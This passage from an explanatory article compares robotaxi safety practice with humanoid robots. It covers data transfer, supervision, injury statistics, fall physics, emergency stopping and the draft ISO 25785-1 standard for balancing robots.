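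The cars never pick anything up, though, so their data contains nothing about how to hold a bolt or a towel. Lambert reports that Tesla has no fleet of robots to collect data as its cars do. Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Sacra concludes that even Tesla is starting over, because a robot cannot learn to handle bins, parts and shelves from road data.

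A fair test would train two identical humanoids, one with software that had already learned from driving and one without, and compare how quickly each learned a new job. Tesla does not appear to have published such a test. The method of training one large network on recordings from many machines with cameras has clearly carried over. Any robot maker can use it, whatever shape its robots have.

Researchers have had more success in moving software between robots that handle objects. Google's RT-2, for example, learned from internet images and recordings of robot arms, and could then handle objects the robots had never encountered. adlrocha expects robots' intelligence to become portable and their bodies interchangeable. This would help all robots, not just humanoids, so it weakens the claim that a general-purpose robot needs a human body. Nicolas Heess of Google DeepMind told a humanoid conference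 in London that general-purpose robots "will come in all shapes and sizes" (Heater (2025), in *How Human Does a Humanoid Robot Need to Look?*).

The history of self-driving is also a reason to be cautious about predictions of when humanoids will be ready. Sanja Fidler, who leads AI research at Nvidia, compares the excitement about humanoids to the mood of 2016 and 2017, when self-driving cars seemed close (*TechCrunch*, "The world is just not quite ready for humanoids yet"). Waymo needed several more years to carry passengers without a driver on a large scale.

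### Safety practices that transfer

Companies that automate cars limit where and when the cars operate, and these limits are called the operational design domain. The same approach works for humanoids, whose domain might be a fenced area with a flat floor, one type of box and trained staff. But a general-purpose robot's selling point is that it has no such limits. Waymo tests one job on many streets, while a humanoid maker would have to test each new job separately, because a robot that is safe with cardboard boxes may not be safe with kitchen knives.

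Robotaxi companies also moved their supervisors out of the cars in stages, first from the driver's seat and then to an office. Humanoid makers have a stronger reason to hurry, because a robot that needs a full-time supervisor saves no labour. Brooks says their plans for home robots all involve a person operating the robot remotely. One Waymo agent can serve dozens of cars, but each remotely operated humanoid needs its own operator. That operator can also see into somebody's home, so Corso rules out human helpers there and recommends that home robots take on one small problem at a time, as cars went from cruise control to lane keeping.

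Crash reporting would transfer easily to other robots. American employers already have to report deaths and serious injuries at work, but there seems to be no equivalent of NHTSA's Standing General Order for less serious accidents with robots. If a home robot knocked over an old person, there might be no public record of it.

For humanoid robots, the equivalent of published mileage is hours worked, and their makers have far too few hours to prove much. Suppose that people doing a certain warehouse job injure a colleague once every 500,000 hours. By the same rule of three that applies to Tesla's unsupervised miles, a robot fleet would have to work 3 × 500,000 = 1.5 million hours without injuring anyone to show that it was at least as safe. Figure's robots at BMW had worked less than a thousandth of that. A fleet of 500 robots working ten hours a day would reach 1.5 million hours in 300 days.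 *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes Agility as aiming for a fleet of this size.

Without figures like these, buyers have to rely on the makers' claims. Automation World's *Why Humanoid Robots May Be the Wrong Bet for Industrial Automation* (2026) says few makers provide credible data on stability or reliability.

### A car can stop, but a walking robot can fall

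A robotaxi's most important safety measure is its ability to stop. A car stands on four wheels, so once the brakes have stopped it, it stays upright without computer control. Lifts are safer still, because an electromagnet holds the brake open and a spring closes it as soon as the power fails.

A two-legged robot stays up only because its computer keeps adjusting its joints. If the power fails, it behaves more like a pole standing on end. Once it has started to tip, its lean roughly doubles every

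0.7 × √(h / g) seconds

where h is the height of its centre of mass and g is 9.8, the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second, every second. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, this is about 0.2 seconds, so a lean of 5 degrees becomes 40 degrees in little more than half a second. If a robot 1.7 metres tall falls stiffly, like a uniform pole, its head reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) = 7.1 metres a second, or about 16 mph.

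Falls become much more dangerous as robots get larger. Brooks points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much. Its centre of mass is also twice as high, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. The G1, the small humanoid that drove the go-kart, is about 1.3 metres tall. A robot with the same proportions but 1.7 metres tall would release nearly three times as much energy in a fall, since (1.7 / 1.3)⁴ ≈ 2.9. Videos of people standing beside small humanoids are therefore a poor guide to how safe it is to stand beside full-size ones.

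The legs are also a hazard. Brooks explains that today's humanoids balance by pushing a lot of energy through strong motors, and if one falls, its legs can swing freely and hit whatever is nearby. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. That distance would rule out helping an old person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid.

The usual way to stop a dangerous machine in a factory is to press a red button that cuts power to its motors. Doing this to a balancing robot could make it fall and cause an accident. Brooks faced a milder version of the problem with Rethink Robotics' Baxter and Sawyer, whose arms could have dropped on somebody when the power went off. His engineers designed a circuit that used the current from the moving motors to brake them, without any outside power. Similar brakes could stop a humanoid's knees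 from folding, but a robot with locked joints can still topple over.

Agility has taken a different approach with a humanoid it unveiled in September 2026 for work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When a person comes round the corner, the robot drops to its knees (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, 2026). This is much like a car pulling over, because a kneeling robot is lower and steadier. But the robot has to detect the person in time and still have power to kneel. A sudden failure in mid-step needs another safeguard, such as a backup power supply.

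A robot on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of this danger because it can brake and stay upright as a car does. Legs are therefore worth the added risk only where wheels cannot go.

### The missing standard

Factories were already using balancing robots when engineers proposed an international standard for them, but ISO had no standard, published or in development, that covered these robots in industry. The existing rules cover industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots, but not the risk of a machine losing its balance while it works.

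ISO's draft 25785-1 applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots with any number of legs or wheels. It excludes robots in homes and public places, road vehicles, robots that people ride, and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely (ISO). A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs.

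Work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a company taking part in the work. By June 2026 the text had reached the committee stage, when national members comment on it and can still change it substantially. European standards bodies have started the process of adopting it under the EU's machinery regulation (Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026)).

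Other groups are working on the gaps in humanoid standards. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) is a report for the engineering association IEEE on what new standards would need to cover. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather warns that existing standards overlook untrained users as well as balance. Overlooking untrained users matters most in homes, where nobody has attended a safety course and children may treat the robot as a toy. China's draft plan calls for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety and ethics. An international standard published in 2026 sets out tests of how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles (Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*), but it does not certify that a robot is safe near people.

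If ISO keeps to its timetable, the industrial standard will be ready around mid-2028, about half a year after Tesla plans to start delivering Optimus to other companies' factories.
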